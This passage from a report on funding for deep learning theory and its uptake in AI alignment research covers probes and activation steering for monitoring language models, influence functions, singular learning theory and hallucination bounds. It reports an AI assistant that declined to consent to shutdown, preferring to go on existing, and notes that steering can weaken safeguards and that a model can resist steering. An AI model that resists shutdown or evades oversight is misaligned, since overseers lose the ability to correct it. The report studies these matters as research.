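The range depends heavily on what counts as theory. A strict definition would include only attempts to explain how networks train, what they represent and when they generalize. It would exclude 18 of the 32 German projects, whose titles suggest they are about equations, simulation, robustness and similar subjects. If the other programs shrank in the same proportion, the range would fall to $6 million to $10 million.

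The best clue to how much Coefficient Giving budgeted for deep learning theory in 2025 is its large call for technical research. It planned to spend roughly $40 million across 21 research areas, according to *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP*. The two areas closest to deep learning theory were the theory of inductive biases and the estimation of rare misbehavior. An even split would have given them about $3.8 million together, well below the mainstream total.

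In 2026 Coefficient Giving made two grants that narrow the gap. It approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at UK AISI. According to *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, the organization brings together members of UK AISI's alignment team and of Timaeus, the group that applies singular learning theory to alignment. Coefficient Giving also gave an initial $10 million to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal this summer, for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The institute is hiring dozens of theorists and begins its first research semester in January, according to Jackson's interview with Tsimerman, *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit* (2026).

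Only $108 million of Resolution's grant is base funding, according to NeuronFeed's *Resolution secures $160M grant to accelerate AI alignment research*. The other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. If a fifth to a half of the base goes to deep learning theory, the field would get $22 million to $54 million from the grant. The Alignment Project might add $4 million to $9 million, and Tsimerman's institute up to $10 million. Over three years, the total would be $8 million to $24 million a year, about the same as the mainstream range.

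The strict definition lowers this figure too. Irving is known for work on debate, which uses ideas from the theory of computation and doesn't explain how networks learn. The total is about $5 million a year if a tenth of Resolution's base funding and a tenth of the Alignment Project's funding qualify, and none of the funding for Tsimerman's institute does. These estimates exclude Schmidt Sciences and ARIA's Safeguarded AI.

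### Why the totals mislead

The most common mistake in comparing budgets is to count all of a program's funding as theory funding. Coefficient Giving's 2026 grants include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which tests ways to control untrustworthy models, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Neither grant is mainly for deep learning theory.

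Estimates of a portfolio's size vary by source. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 portfolio at $400 million, $49 million more than the funder's own figure, because it adds up public grants from two broader funds.

A gift reported in two currencies can be mistaken for two gifts. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives the company's contribution to the Alignment Project as $7.5 million, while the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives the same contribution as £5.6 million. Gifts between funders can also be counted twice, since Open Philanthropy's $5 million for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems appears in its own total and probably in NSF's.

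Universities' overhead charges also affect how much research a grant buys. If a university adds 55% to a project's direct costs, a $1 million grant pays for about $645,000 of research. At the Simons Foundation's rate of 20%, it pays for about $833,000.

Funders may pay announced sums in installments, as with the Austin institute's, or not at all. The British government said in February 2026 that a second round of the Alignment Project would follow, but UK AISI now says it is unlikely to run a similar program this year.

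Finally, a count of researchers would include some people twice. Surya Ganguli directs the Simons Foundation's physics collaboration, and he and the Stanford physicist Eva Silverstein also hold Alignment Project grants.

### Whether safety funders should leave theory to mainstream agencies

A safety-motivated funder could reasonably leave deep learning theory to NSF and its counterparts, which already pay for it and have reviewers who can judge a proof. Hardly any of them would pay to test whether a model could sabotage its developers without getting caught, so safety money may do more good if spent on such tests. Theory is also slow. Each NSF–Simons team had five years for its first plan, while Coefficient Giving thinks that AI could transform society within a few years. And some theory, like the physics collaboration's work on cheaper training, could speed up the AI development that safety-motivated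 funders worry about.

Open Philanthropy's call partly supports this view. The funder advised researchers to answer questions about current language models with thorough experiments instead of mathematics wherever possible.

But Open Philanthropy gives a good reply in the same call. It expects theory to become more necessary as AI improves, because the possible inputs and outputs will become harder to search and "we may have reason to distrust the outputs of our AIs." If a model can recognize experiments, its behavior in them is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Mainstream calls rarely include questions about such models. The main exception is AI Forge, which seeks tests for deception, but its projects last only 12 months.

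Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that because human values are complex, many datasets that look suitable for alignment may favor a dangerous solution that is simpler than those values. A theorist who studies average error on data like the training data has no reason to distinguish the dangerous solution from the right one if both have the same error.

The case for leaving general theory to mainstream funders also depends on those funders continuing to pay for it, which the White House's attempt to cut NSF's budget put in doubt. If mainstream support shrinks, safety funders can't count on others to fund that theory.

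Safety-motivated funders have mostly decided to pay for some theory themselves. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* deliberately favors areas that its organizers think the AI safety community underrates. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution invites applications from theorists who want to move quickly on alignment.

The division of labor makes sense for questions like benign overfitting, which mainstream agencies have funded well and which bear only indirectly on severe risks. It makes less sense for scheming and concealed goals, where a safety funder can often pay a researcher whom mainstream agencies already support to study a further question.

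The Stanford grant is an example. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed a training method called Energy Conserving Descent. Ordinary gradient descent behaves like a ball that loses energy and settles in whichever valley it reaches, while their method behaves more like a frictionless ball that keeps moving. They designed it so that the places it visits follow a known probability distribution, which could make the result of training easier to predict.

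Silverstein and Ganguli will use the Alignment Project's money to test the method at a larger scale. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, they will also examine whether it can steer training toward "more complex, aligned solutions rather than simpler, misaligned ones." This is the choice between $C$ and $S$ in Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues' worked example. Silverstein and Ganguli's project can receive at most £1 million (about $1.3 million), which is less than the physics collaboration can receive in a single year.

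## From a theory of feature learning to steering language models

Mainstream funding for deep learning theory has helped produce at least one tool for overseeing language models. Mikhail Belkin, a member of the Berkeley-led NSF–Simons team, and three co-authors made a claim about how neural networks learn features. Just over two years later, he and some of those co-authors were using the mathematics behind it to detect errors and harmful content inside language models and to change the models' output.

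### Directions that change the output

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed that each layer of a trained network amplifies the directions in its input to which the output is most sensitive. They measure sensitivity with the average gradient outer product. The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ lists how fast the output changes as each entry of the input $x$ increases. Multiplying this list, as a column, by itself, as a row, gives a matrix, and the average over $n$ training examples is

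$$M=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top.$$

Take $f(x)=x_1^2$, where the two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and follow a standard bell curve. The gradient is $(2x_1,\,0)$, and the average of $x_1^2$ is 1, so over many examples

$$M=\mathbb E\begin{pmatrix}4x_1^2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The output depends only on $x_1$. Averaging the gradient would not show this, because the positive and negative values of $2x_1$ average to zero. The matrix can also show a direction that combines several inputs. For $f(x)=(x_1+x_2)^2$, all four entries are 8, and the leading eigenvector points along the diagonal $(1,1)$.

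A layer with weights $W$ maps a unit vector $v$ to a vector of length $\|Wv\|$, whose square is $v^\top W^\top Wv$. Radhakrishnan and colleagues propose, as an ansatz (an educated guess to be checked), that $W^\top W$ is proportional to $M$ when $M$ is computed from the input to that layer.

They trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 tabular datasets. The median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. For four tasks with photographs of faces, the correlation in the first layer was at least 0.97.

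In another experiment, a network learned to tell whether the person in a photograph was wearing lipstick, with about 91% accuracy on test images. Both matrices showed that it relied mainly on the eyes. When the researchers put the same lips in every photograph, accuracy fell by less than 4%, but when they put the same eyes in every photograph, it fell by 27%, to slightly better than chance. A developer who saw only the 91% score would have thought the network had learned to look at the lips.

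Some agreement between the matrices is automatic. If $f(x)=g(Wx)$, the chain rule gives $\nabla f(x)=W^\top\nabla g(Wx)$, so the output can be sensitive only to directions that the layer passes on. Some of the proofs cover only a single training example or a single training step, and the theorem for deep networks assumes that the later layers are random and infinitely wide. That theorem holds for any first-layer weights, so it explains why the matrices match but not which features the network will learn.

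### Recursive feature machines

Better evidence comes from a method that learns features without a neural network. An ordinary kernel method judges similarity by a fixed rule, which limits what it can learn from a moderate number of examples. A recursive feature machine (RFM) adjusts the rule to the task:

1. Set $M$ to the identity matrix, so that distance has its ordinary meaning.
2. Fit a kernel model in which the similarity of two inputs is $K_M(x,z)=\exp\left(-\gamma\sqrt{(x-z)^\top M(x-z)}\right)$, where $\gamma$ sets how fast similarity fades with distance.
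3. Compute the average gradient outer product of the fitted model and use it as the new $M$.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop after a chosen number of rounds.

If $M$ became the matrix for $x_1^2$, the distance between two inputs would be $2|x_1-z_1|$. The points $(1,0)$ and $(1,5)$, which start 5 apart, would be 0 apart. The model could then correctly predict the answer at one point from the answer at the other, since both are 1.

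Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared RFMs with other methods on the 121 collections.

| Method | Average accuracy | Share of collections on which it came within 95% of the best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RFM | 85.4% | 86.0% |
| The same kernel without feature learning | 83.8% | 74.4% |
| Neural tangent kernel | 82.7% | 68.6% |
| Random forest | 82.0% | 68.6% |
| Neural network | 79.4% | 53.7% |

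The RFMs took 40 minutes in total, and the neural networks took five hours on the same kind of machine. Feature learning accounts for the whole difference between the first two rows, about 1.6 percentage points on average.

RFMs also learn much the same features as networks. On 12 tasks with photographs of faces, the leading direction in the RFM's matrix had a correlation above 0.99 with the leading direction in a network's first layer. When the researchers put a small star in the corner of pictures of planes and trucks, with a color that indicated the answer, both methods learned to rely on the star as a shortcut.

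These results don't show that RFMs can replace deep networks in general. Neural networks have never been as dominant on tabular data as on images and text, and this version of the RFM learns only features of the raw input. Radhakrishnan and colleagues left transformers for later work.

### Finding a concept in a language model

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. In *Aggregate and conquer* (2025), Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan, Boix-Adserà and Belkin used RFMs to find directions in the space of activations that correspond to concepts such as dishonesty or Shakespearean English.

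The researchers start with prompts labeled as containing the concept or not. As few as 64 can be enough. They run the prompts through the language model and record the last token's activations in every layer. For each layer, they train an RFM to predict the labels from the activations. The leading eigenvector of the RFM's matrix is the direction to which the prediction is most sensitive, and they use it as the layer's concept vector.

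To detect the concept in a new text, they measure how far the activations in each layer extend along that layer's vector. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so this gives 32 numbers. A small final model combines them to predict whether the concept is present.

To steer the language model, they add the concept vector $c_\ell$ to the activations $a_\ell$ in layer $\ell$ while the model is writing:

$$a_\ell\;\to\;a_\ell+\varepsilon\,c_\ell$$

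The number $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the steering, and a negative value suppresses the concept. Suppose the activations were just two numbers, $(2,1)$, with $c=(0.6,\,0.8)$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$. The new activations are $(2.3,\,1.4)$. Their component along $c$ rises from 2 to 2.5, and their component perpendicular to $c$ stays the same. Steering doesn't change the model's weights, so an operator can turn it off at any time.

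The paper came out in February 2025. A year later, the journal *Science* published the work under the title *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, as MIT News reported.

### Comparison with simpler probes

A probe is a small model that predicts something from a language model's activations. Alignment researchers used probes long before this work, mostly with linear or logistic regression, so the useful comparison is between RFMs and those methods. The 2025 paper reports results for both.

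The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of a detector's alarms that are correct with the share of real cases it catches. A perfect detector scores 1. The hallucination rows use Llama-3.1-8B, and the other three rows use the larger Llama-3.3-70B. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was prompted to judge the texts.

| Benchmark | What the detector looks for | Best version with an RFM | Best version with only linear or logistic regression | GPT-4o |
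|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Hallucinated answers | 0.939 | 0.934 | 0.661 |
| FAVA | Hallucinations in a passage | 0.652 | 0.620 | 0.660 |
| HaluEval-Wild | Types of query likely to cause hallucinations | 0.674 | 0.658 | 0.404 |
| AgentHarm | Harmful content | 0.850 | 0.825 | 0.127 |
| ToxicChat | Toxic content | 0.751 | 0.754 | 0.544 |
| TruthGen | Untruthful content | 0.909 | 0.907 | 0.899 |

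The probes usually beat GPT-4o by a wide margin, but RFMs beat the simpler probes only slightly. On HaluEval-Wild, which had only 50 test queries, the difference is well within the margin of error. Most of the advantage over GPT-4o therefore comes from reading activations and having labeled examples (about 12,000 for HaluEval) rather than from the new theory. On ToxicChat, a small model that other researchers had trained for that benchmark scored 0.772, better than any of the probes.

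Combining layers sometimes helped more than using RFMs did. In one test, Beaglehole and colleagues used directions learned from question answering to detect hallucinations in other kinds of responses. Linear regression scored 0.617 with the best single layer and 0.711 with all layers combined. The best combination that used an RFM scored 0.721.

Even the best detector, which was right 93.8% of the time on HaluEval, would raise many false alarms in ordinary use. If 1% of a chatbot's answers were hallucinated and the detector were equally accurate on good and bad answers, then out of 10,000 answers it would catch 94 of the 100 hallucinations but also flag 614 good answers. Only about 13% of its alarms would be correct. The detector could still be useful for choosing which answers to check, but not for blocking them automatically.

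The result on untruthful content shows that a probe can detect from Llama's activations that a text is false. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written many of the statements in TruthGen, and Llama only read them, so the result doesn't show that a probe can detect a model's own attempts to deceive. Alignment researchers want to detect such attempts, but nobody has reliably labeled examples of them to train a probe on.

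### Steering, and why it sometimes failed

The advantage of RFMs was clearer in some of the steering experiments. Beaglehole and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-2-9B programs in Python, asked the models to return them in Python, and steered the models toward JavaScript. GPT-4o rated the results, and RFM vectors did best overall. Principal component analysis, a standard method that doesn't use labels in the same way, produced no valid translations. The researchers checked 15 top-rated programs by hand, and 14 ran and passed at least five tests. All the methods did about equally well at translating between human languages.

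RFMs can also learn from graded labels. The researchers trained one on product reviews with ratings from 1 to 5, then steered the models to write reviews of 100 invented "average" products. By changing $\varepsilon$, they could get mildly positive or negative reviews as well as extreme ones. The researchers also showed that steering can weaken a model's safeguards.

A direction found by distinguishing two kinds of text can also turn one kind into the other, which is puzzling. For example, a model might represent each English sentence as $(0,a)$ and its Chinese translation as $(1,a+5)$, where $a$ is a number between 0 and 100 that depends on the meaning. A detector needs only the direction $(1,0)$, because the first number identifies the language. But adding $(1,0)$ to an English sentence gives $(1,a)$, a Chinese sentence with a different meaning. Translation requires adding $(1,5)$. Beaglehole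 and colleagues make this point and call the link between detection and steering an open question.

The later version of the work tested 512 concepts in five groups: fears, moods, personas, experts in different subjects, and people who love particular places. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B and found that success depended heavily on which of the last four tokens in the prompt the method read activations from. These four tokens are the same in every prompt and mark where the model's reply begins.

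| Group of concepts | Steered successfully with the original token | With the first of the four tokens | With a token chosen separately for each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 10.3% | 74.5% | 72.7% |
| Lovers of a place | 20.0% | 76.7% | 77.9% |
| Personas | 62.5% | 46.4% | 62.7% |
| Experts | 54.7% | 36.3% | 78.6% |
| Moods | 99.0% | 72.5% | 99.0% |
| Average | 49.3% | 61.3% | 78.2% |

Choosing one of four tokens in each of 32 layers allows about 18 billion billion combinations, too many to test. The prompts that contain a concept begin with an instruction, for example to play someone who is afraid of marriage. In each layer, Davarmanesh and colleagues picked the token with the most attention to that instruction. They also replaced the yes-or-no labels with the amount of attention, and steered only the layers where attention to the instruction was significantly high. With all three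 changes, they could steer about 95% of the concepts.

Their group includes one of the original authors, and their paper calls existing steering methods "remarkably brittle". The choice of token had a similar effect on four simpler methods, so the problem was not specific to RFMs. A failed attempt to steer or detect something is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it. Someone checking a model for a dangerous concept could read the wrong token and conclude that the model lacked the concept.

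### Who paid for each step

The 2022 and 2025 papers acknowledge the same two awards from NSF and the Simons Foundation, both for the Berkeley-led team. Both papers also acknowledge TILOS, an NSF-funded institute led by UC San Diego, and computing time on NSF-supported machines. The Eric and Wendy Schmidt Center at the Broad Institute, a biomedical research institute, supported Radhakrishnan. The 2025 paper also acknowledges the US Office of Naval Research. UC San Diego Today's *A new method to steer AI output uncovers vulnerabilities and potential improvements* lists NSF, the Simons Foundation, TILOS and the Office of Naval Research as funders for the version in *Science*.

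No safety-motivated funder appears in any of these lists. The timing also gives more reason to credit the NSF–Simons program than it did for benign overfitting, because both papers came out during the team's five years of funding.

The team's original plan did not mention language models or steering. By the time of the steering paper, Belkin gave reasons for the work that a safety-motivated funder might share. He said in UC San Diego's *Steering AI* that language models could be unpredictable or even harmful, and that the method could make AI safer and more reliable.

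### Tests by other researchers

Outside researchers have often tested steering, but mostly with vectors found by other methods. *SteeringControl* (2025), a benchmark for steering against bias, harmful output and hallucination, covers five popular methods but not RFMs. It also measures side effects, such as whether a model steered away from harmful output flatters users more. Beaglehole and colleagues did not measure such effects systematically in their 2025 paper.

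Their comparison on programming languages also left out the obvious alternative of asking the model for JavaScript. *AXBENCH* (2025), another benchmark, was designed to compare steering with prompting and with further training. *Mind the coherence gap*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reported a small test on two Llama models in which plain prompting did about as well as anything else, while a commercial steering tool made the answers less coherent. Radhakrishnan answered this kind of objection in an interview with MIT News, saying that steering can bring out concepts in ways that prompting cannot. This claim is most plausible when an overseer suspects that a model is withholding something, since asking it may not help.

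A more basic criticism is that a direction may not stand for a concept. If it does, a longer vector should produce more of the same concept, and the sum of two vectors should produce both concepts. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model toward a different task at each of four strengths. He also trained two vectors that each steer toward their own task, but whose sum steers toward an unrelated one. Beaglehole and colleagues rely on adding vectors when they steer toward two concepts at once.

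Hewitt built his vectors to behave this way, so they don't show that vectors from an RFM would do the same. The experiments with product reviews suggest that some RFM directions behave roughly as the simple picture predicts. But an overseer can't assume that a vector is safe at one strength because it was safe at another, or that two tested vectors are safe together.

Alignment researchers have shown interest in steering, but there is little sign that they have adopted this version. Braun, writing on the Alignment Forum about work by two academic groups, reports that many steering methods fail outside the setting they were trained in and that the usual measures exaggerate their effects.

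Large models may also partly undo the steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B off topic using vectors from a different method. The model sometimes stopped, wrote that something was wrong and returned to the original question while the steering was still on. They found 26 internal features linked to this behavior, and switching them off reduced the corrections by 25%. Beaglehole and colleagues used the same model for detection, but nobody has reported whether it also corrects itself when steered with RFM vectors.

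## Whether theory results reach alignment researchers

A theory result reaches alignment researchers if they use a method that came from it, change a research plan because of it, or gain a colleague who worked on it. Citing a paper is weaker evidence, and so is attending the same meeting, as theorists and alignment researchers did at the 2025 safety workshop in Berkeley. Belkin and his co-authors turned a theory of feature learning into a steering method, but few alignment researchers seem to have adopted it.

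### Surveys and agendas

Nobody appears to have measured how often alignment researchers use deep learning theory. The closest studies map AI safety research for other purposes. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) found that publications rose markedly from 2015. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) charts which terms occur together in the titles and abstracts of peer-reviewed safety papers and finds four clusters, including one on safe reinforcement learning and one on supervised learning. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) uses author and venue records to study the divide between safety and ethics research.

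Shared terms can't show whether a paper relies on a theorem. A review of peer-reviewed papers also misses work posted on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

Deep learning theorists' questions appear in three alignment research agendas, as a minority interest in each. Two of the 21 areas in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call were close to deep learning theory, and UK AISI's agenda has a section on learning theory. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) invites mathematicians into the field under four headings, one of which covers generalization and training dynamics. However, three agendas are a tiny sample, and an agenda lists what its writers hope to learn rather than what they already use.

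The histories of three ideas show in more detail how theory results can reach alignment researchers. All three ideas did reach them, so the histories can't show how often this happens.

### Influence functions

In the 1970s, statisticians wanted to know how far a single bad measurement could distort an estimate. Frank Hampel's influence function, from 1974, gives an approximate answer without recalculating the estimate. Take the measurements 1, 2, 3 and 10, whose average is 4. The last one is 6 above the average and has a quarter of the weight, so the method predicts that removing it would lower the average by 6/4, to 2.5. The true answer is 2. With a thousand measurements, the prediction would be off by about 0.1% of the change.

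Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought the idea into deep learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). They asked which training examples were responsible for a network's answer. If $\hat\theta$ stands for the trained weights, giving a little extra weight $\epsilon$ to a training example $z$ changes them at the rate

$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

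$L$ is the loss on that example, and $H$ is the Hessian of the average training loss, which describes the loss's curvature. The gradient gives the direction in which the example moves the weights, and $H^{-1}$ accounts for how much that movement would raise the loss on the rest of the data. Multiplying the result by the gradient of the model's confidence in an answer gives the example's influence on that answer. As *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) explains, a positive score means the model would be less confident without the example.

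For a model with 52 billion weights, $H$ would have about $2.7\times10^{21}$ entries, too many to store. The usual method avoids storing $H$, but it could take thousands of steps, each requiring about as much computation as a gradient, and nobody had applied it to a model with more than 300 million weights. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, replaced $H$ with an approximation that is much easier to invert. They also processed the training texts once for dozens of questions, instead of once for each question. These changes let them study Anthropic's models with up to 52 billion weights, though they covered only one type of layer.

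Other researchers had found that influence functions were bad at predicting the effects of retraining a network. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) reinterpreted them as estimating something narrower, roughly how a trained model would respond to an example while staying close to its present state. Grosse and colleagues tested their approximation against this narrower quantity. They left open how much it reveals about training as a whole, and expected it to miss events such as the formation of a complex new mechanism.

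One of their cases came directly from alignment research. An AI assistant, asked to consent to being shut down, had replied that it would prefer to go on existing and learning. For a model with 810 million weights, the 20 most influential training texts mostly shared words with the reply. One was about Anglican churches in the American colonies that had grown used to "existing" without a bishop. For a model with 52 billion weights, the most influential text was a science fiction scene in which a ship's computer, Hal, pleads with its crew to stay. Another influential text described a man close to death in a desert.

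This suggests that the larger model drew on stories about survival rather than a stock phrase. It doesn't settle whether the assistant had anything like a goal of its own. Grosse and colleagues computed the influences for the pretrained model, not for the assistant, which had been trained further, and they could search only part of the pretraining data. They also found a surprising weakness in how the models generalize. A training text had almost no influence if its key phrases came in the opposite order from those in the question.

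Anthropic's study, which the AI company ran on its own models, meets the first test, that a method is in use. Its three core researchers had also moved at least partly to the company, holding posts there as well as at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute. The NSF–Simons program can't have funded the earlier steps, since Koh and Liang's paper came out three years before the program began. But theory has contributed since then. Simon and colleagues count newer methods, based on the neural tangent kernel, for tracing behavior to training data among the practical benefits of deep learning theory.

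### Singular learning theory

The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe and his students worked on singular learning theory for about two decades, mostly on their own. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, later helped bring it into alignment research. In the interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (Filan, 2024), Murfet explained that the standard theorems of statistics assume that changing a model's parameters always changes what it does. Watanabe's theory drops this assumption, which fails for neural networks.

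The central quantity in singular learning theory is the learning coefficient $\lambda$, which Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use in their worked case to measure a solution's complexity. Near a solution, the weight settings with loss within $\epsilon$ of the minimum fill a volume that shrinks roughly like $\epsilon^\lambda$ as $\epsilon$ shrinks. If the loss is a sum of ten squared weights, all ten must be close to zero and $\lambda$ is 10/2, or 5. If it is a sum of only eight, the other two weights can take any value and $\lambda$ is 4. Making $\epsilon$ a hundred times smaller then shrinks the volume by a factor of $10^8$ instead of $10^{10}$. A lower coefficient therefore means a simpler solution that lets the weights vary more, and Bayesian inference gives it a higher probability if the losses are equal.

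Alignment researchers changed the theory in two ways. First, they needed a number for one particular trained network. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) supplied a version that applies near a single setting of the weights. (Its reference list includes the random-label experiment and work on deep linear networks, so its authors also drew on mainstream theory.) *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) gives the estimate as

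$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\,\big(\mathbb E[\ell_n(w)]-\ell_n(w^*)\big).$$

Here $w^*$ is the trained network, $\ell_n$ its average loss on $n$ examples, and $w$ a randomly perturbed copy. The number $\beta$ controls how strongly the sampling favors low-loss copies. When the loss is a sum of $d$ squares, each square adds $1/(2n\beta)$ to the average loss of the copies, so the formula gives the correct value, $d/2$.

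The second change was from Bayesian inference, the subject of Watanabe's theorems, to gradient descent. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) acknowledges that the Bayesian case is the best understood. Murfet told Filan that nobody had rigorously justified applying the theory's predictions about stages of learning to ordinary training. His group applied them anyway and checked the result by experiment. In transformers with about three million weights, the group found four or five stages of training that were mostly invisible in the loss curve. Murfet said it was still unclear whether such stages matter in very large models.

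The question of scale is still open. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) points out that researchers can measure the coefficient automatically for every part of a model at every stage of training. But the measurement can't identify which computation has changed, and a pretrained language model has no independently known mechanism to check it against. Watanabe now writes about alignment too. In *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024), he warns that inspecting a network's weights can't establish whether it has learned what its designer intended, because a weight has no unique role.

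Timaeus, a nonprofit, took up singular learning theory as its main tool. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, describes using the theory to interpret a model after training and to choose training data that lead to the intended result. *Patterning* (2026) pursues the second use by working out how changes in the data affect a model's internal structure.

Of the three cases, this is the strongest evidence that theory changed a research plan, because an entire organization formed its plan around the theory. The theory also led people to change organizations. Murfet had joined Timaeus by the spring of 2025, and members of Timaeus have since joined Resolution, which Coefficient Giving funds. That funding is motivated by safety, while the theory came out of academic mathematics. Alignment researchers still lack a demonstration that the coefficient can predict a dangerous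 behavior in a large model before other tests reveal it.

### The hallucination theorem

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that a language model can be forced to make things up even if its training data contain no mistakes. The theorem applies to arbitrary facts that nobody could work out from other facts, such as what someone had for lunch.

Suppose the training data contain ten statements of this kind. One fact appears three times, another three times, a third twice, and the last two once each. Two of the ten statements, or 20%, are facts that appear only once. An old statistical rule, the Good–Turing estimate, then puts the chance that the next statement will be a new fact at about 20%. (Ten statements are too few for a reliable estimate, but the rule works well with many.)

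Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if the probabilities it gives to statements match how often such statements occur in real text. New facts make up about 20% of real statements, so a calibrated model must devote about 20% of its output to statements that were not in its training data. It can't tell which of these are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones. Nearly all of that 20% will therefore be false. With probability at least 99%, and under an assumption that no unseen statement stands out as especially likely,

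$$\text{hallucination rate}\;\ge\; s-m-\frac{300\,F}{H}-\frac{7}{\sqrt n}.$$

Here $s$ is the share of facts seen once, $m$ measures how far the model is from calibration, $F/H$ is the ratio of true statements to possible false ones, and $n$ is the number of training statements. For a perfectly calibrated model with $s=0.2$ and a million training statements, the guarantee depends heavily on that ratio:

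| False statements for each true one | Amount subtracted for the ratio | Guaranteed hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| 364 | 0.82 | None |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 16.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 19.3% |

The first row fits birthdays, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The rough argument still applies there, but the inequality gives no useful guarantee. *Innovation* (2026) also notes that without one of the regularity assumptions, the bound becomes vacuous once the training set is too large compared with the number of unseen statements.

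Kalai and Vempala did not conclude that hallucination is inevitable. Books and articles usually appear many times in the training data, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent references. There is also no statistical reason for it to get arithmetic wrong. Post-training can also reduce hallucination by making the model less calibrated.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, made the theorem more realistic. They added user prompts and the option of answering "I don't know", and they connected hallucination to an ordinary classification problem. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid texts and half are random errors. The language model sorts them by accepting any text to which it gives a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. Each error has a weight of $1/(2|E|)$ in the test, so the model is at least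 twice as likely to generate any error it accepts. In general,

$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\;2\times\text{misclassification rate}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta,$$

where $|V|$ is the number of valid texts and $\delta$ is another measure of poor calibration. The ratio now appears without the factor of 300, so for birthdays it is only about 0.003. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to be wrong about at least 20% of them after the first stage of training.

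Kalai and colleagues also explain why later training doesn't remove hallucination. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, which is better than admitting ignorance. If wrong answers lost a point, the same guess would average −0.8. They therefore want to change the scoring of the main benchmarks instead of adding more tests for hallucination.

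Mainstream funders supported both papers. In each, Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech acknowledges a Simons Investigator award and an NSF award, though the NSF awards are different. The first NSF award also supported papers on feedback in neural networks and on how groups of brain cells might learn. The theorem reached OpenAI partly because Adam Kalai, who helped prove it at Microsoft Research, moved there. OpenAI employed him and two of his three co-authors on the second paper.

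It is less clear that the research on hallucinations reached alignment researchers, since Open Philanthropy's 2025 call gave the topic low priority. But its argument about scoring applies more widely, because developers who reward confident answers shouldn't expect a model to admit uncertainty when it matters.

### Why results travel slowly

Theorists usually prove results in idealized settings, so all three ideas needed substantial changes before anyone could use them on language models. The first hallucination theorem did not model prompts, and Watanabe's theorems did not cover gradient descent. A result can reach alignment researchers only if somebody understands both the original assumptions and the system that violates them. In all three cases, some of the people who adapted the ideas worked in both fields or moved between them.

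Theorists and alignment researchers also prefer different kinds of results. Simon and colleagues favor accurate predictions of average behavior over worst-case guarantees, while many alignment researchers worry about rare or deliberate failures. Even the error bounds for language-model judges, which are among the tightest in the field, apply only to the average error over prompts from a known source.

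Academic habits also make it harder for theory results to reach alignment researchers. Simon and colleagues complain that machine learning conferences reward technical complexity and undervalue simple ideas that others could use. Levine says that mathematicians have often marginalized themselves by treating subjects such as cryptography and statistics as outside their field, and hopes they won't do the same with AI safety.

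Theory results can also be slow to reach alignment researchers. Influence functions took 43 years to get from statistics to deep learning and another six to reach large language models. Nearly two years passed between the first hallucination paper and the second. Models change in the meantime, and Anthropic's researchers said that even the 52-billion-weight model in their study was far smaller than the leading models of 2023. An experimental finding about an older model may not hold for newer ones, though a general theorem can.

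### Whether a useful theory is coming

Simon and colleagues argue that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging, and propose calling it learning mechanics. They cite five kinds of progress: models that theorists can solve exactly, informative limits such as infinite width, simple laws that hold across many networks, a better understanding of training settings, and similar behavior in very different systems. They expect answers to ten open problems within a decade, including how to predict the steepness of scaling laws.

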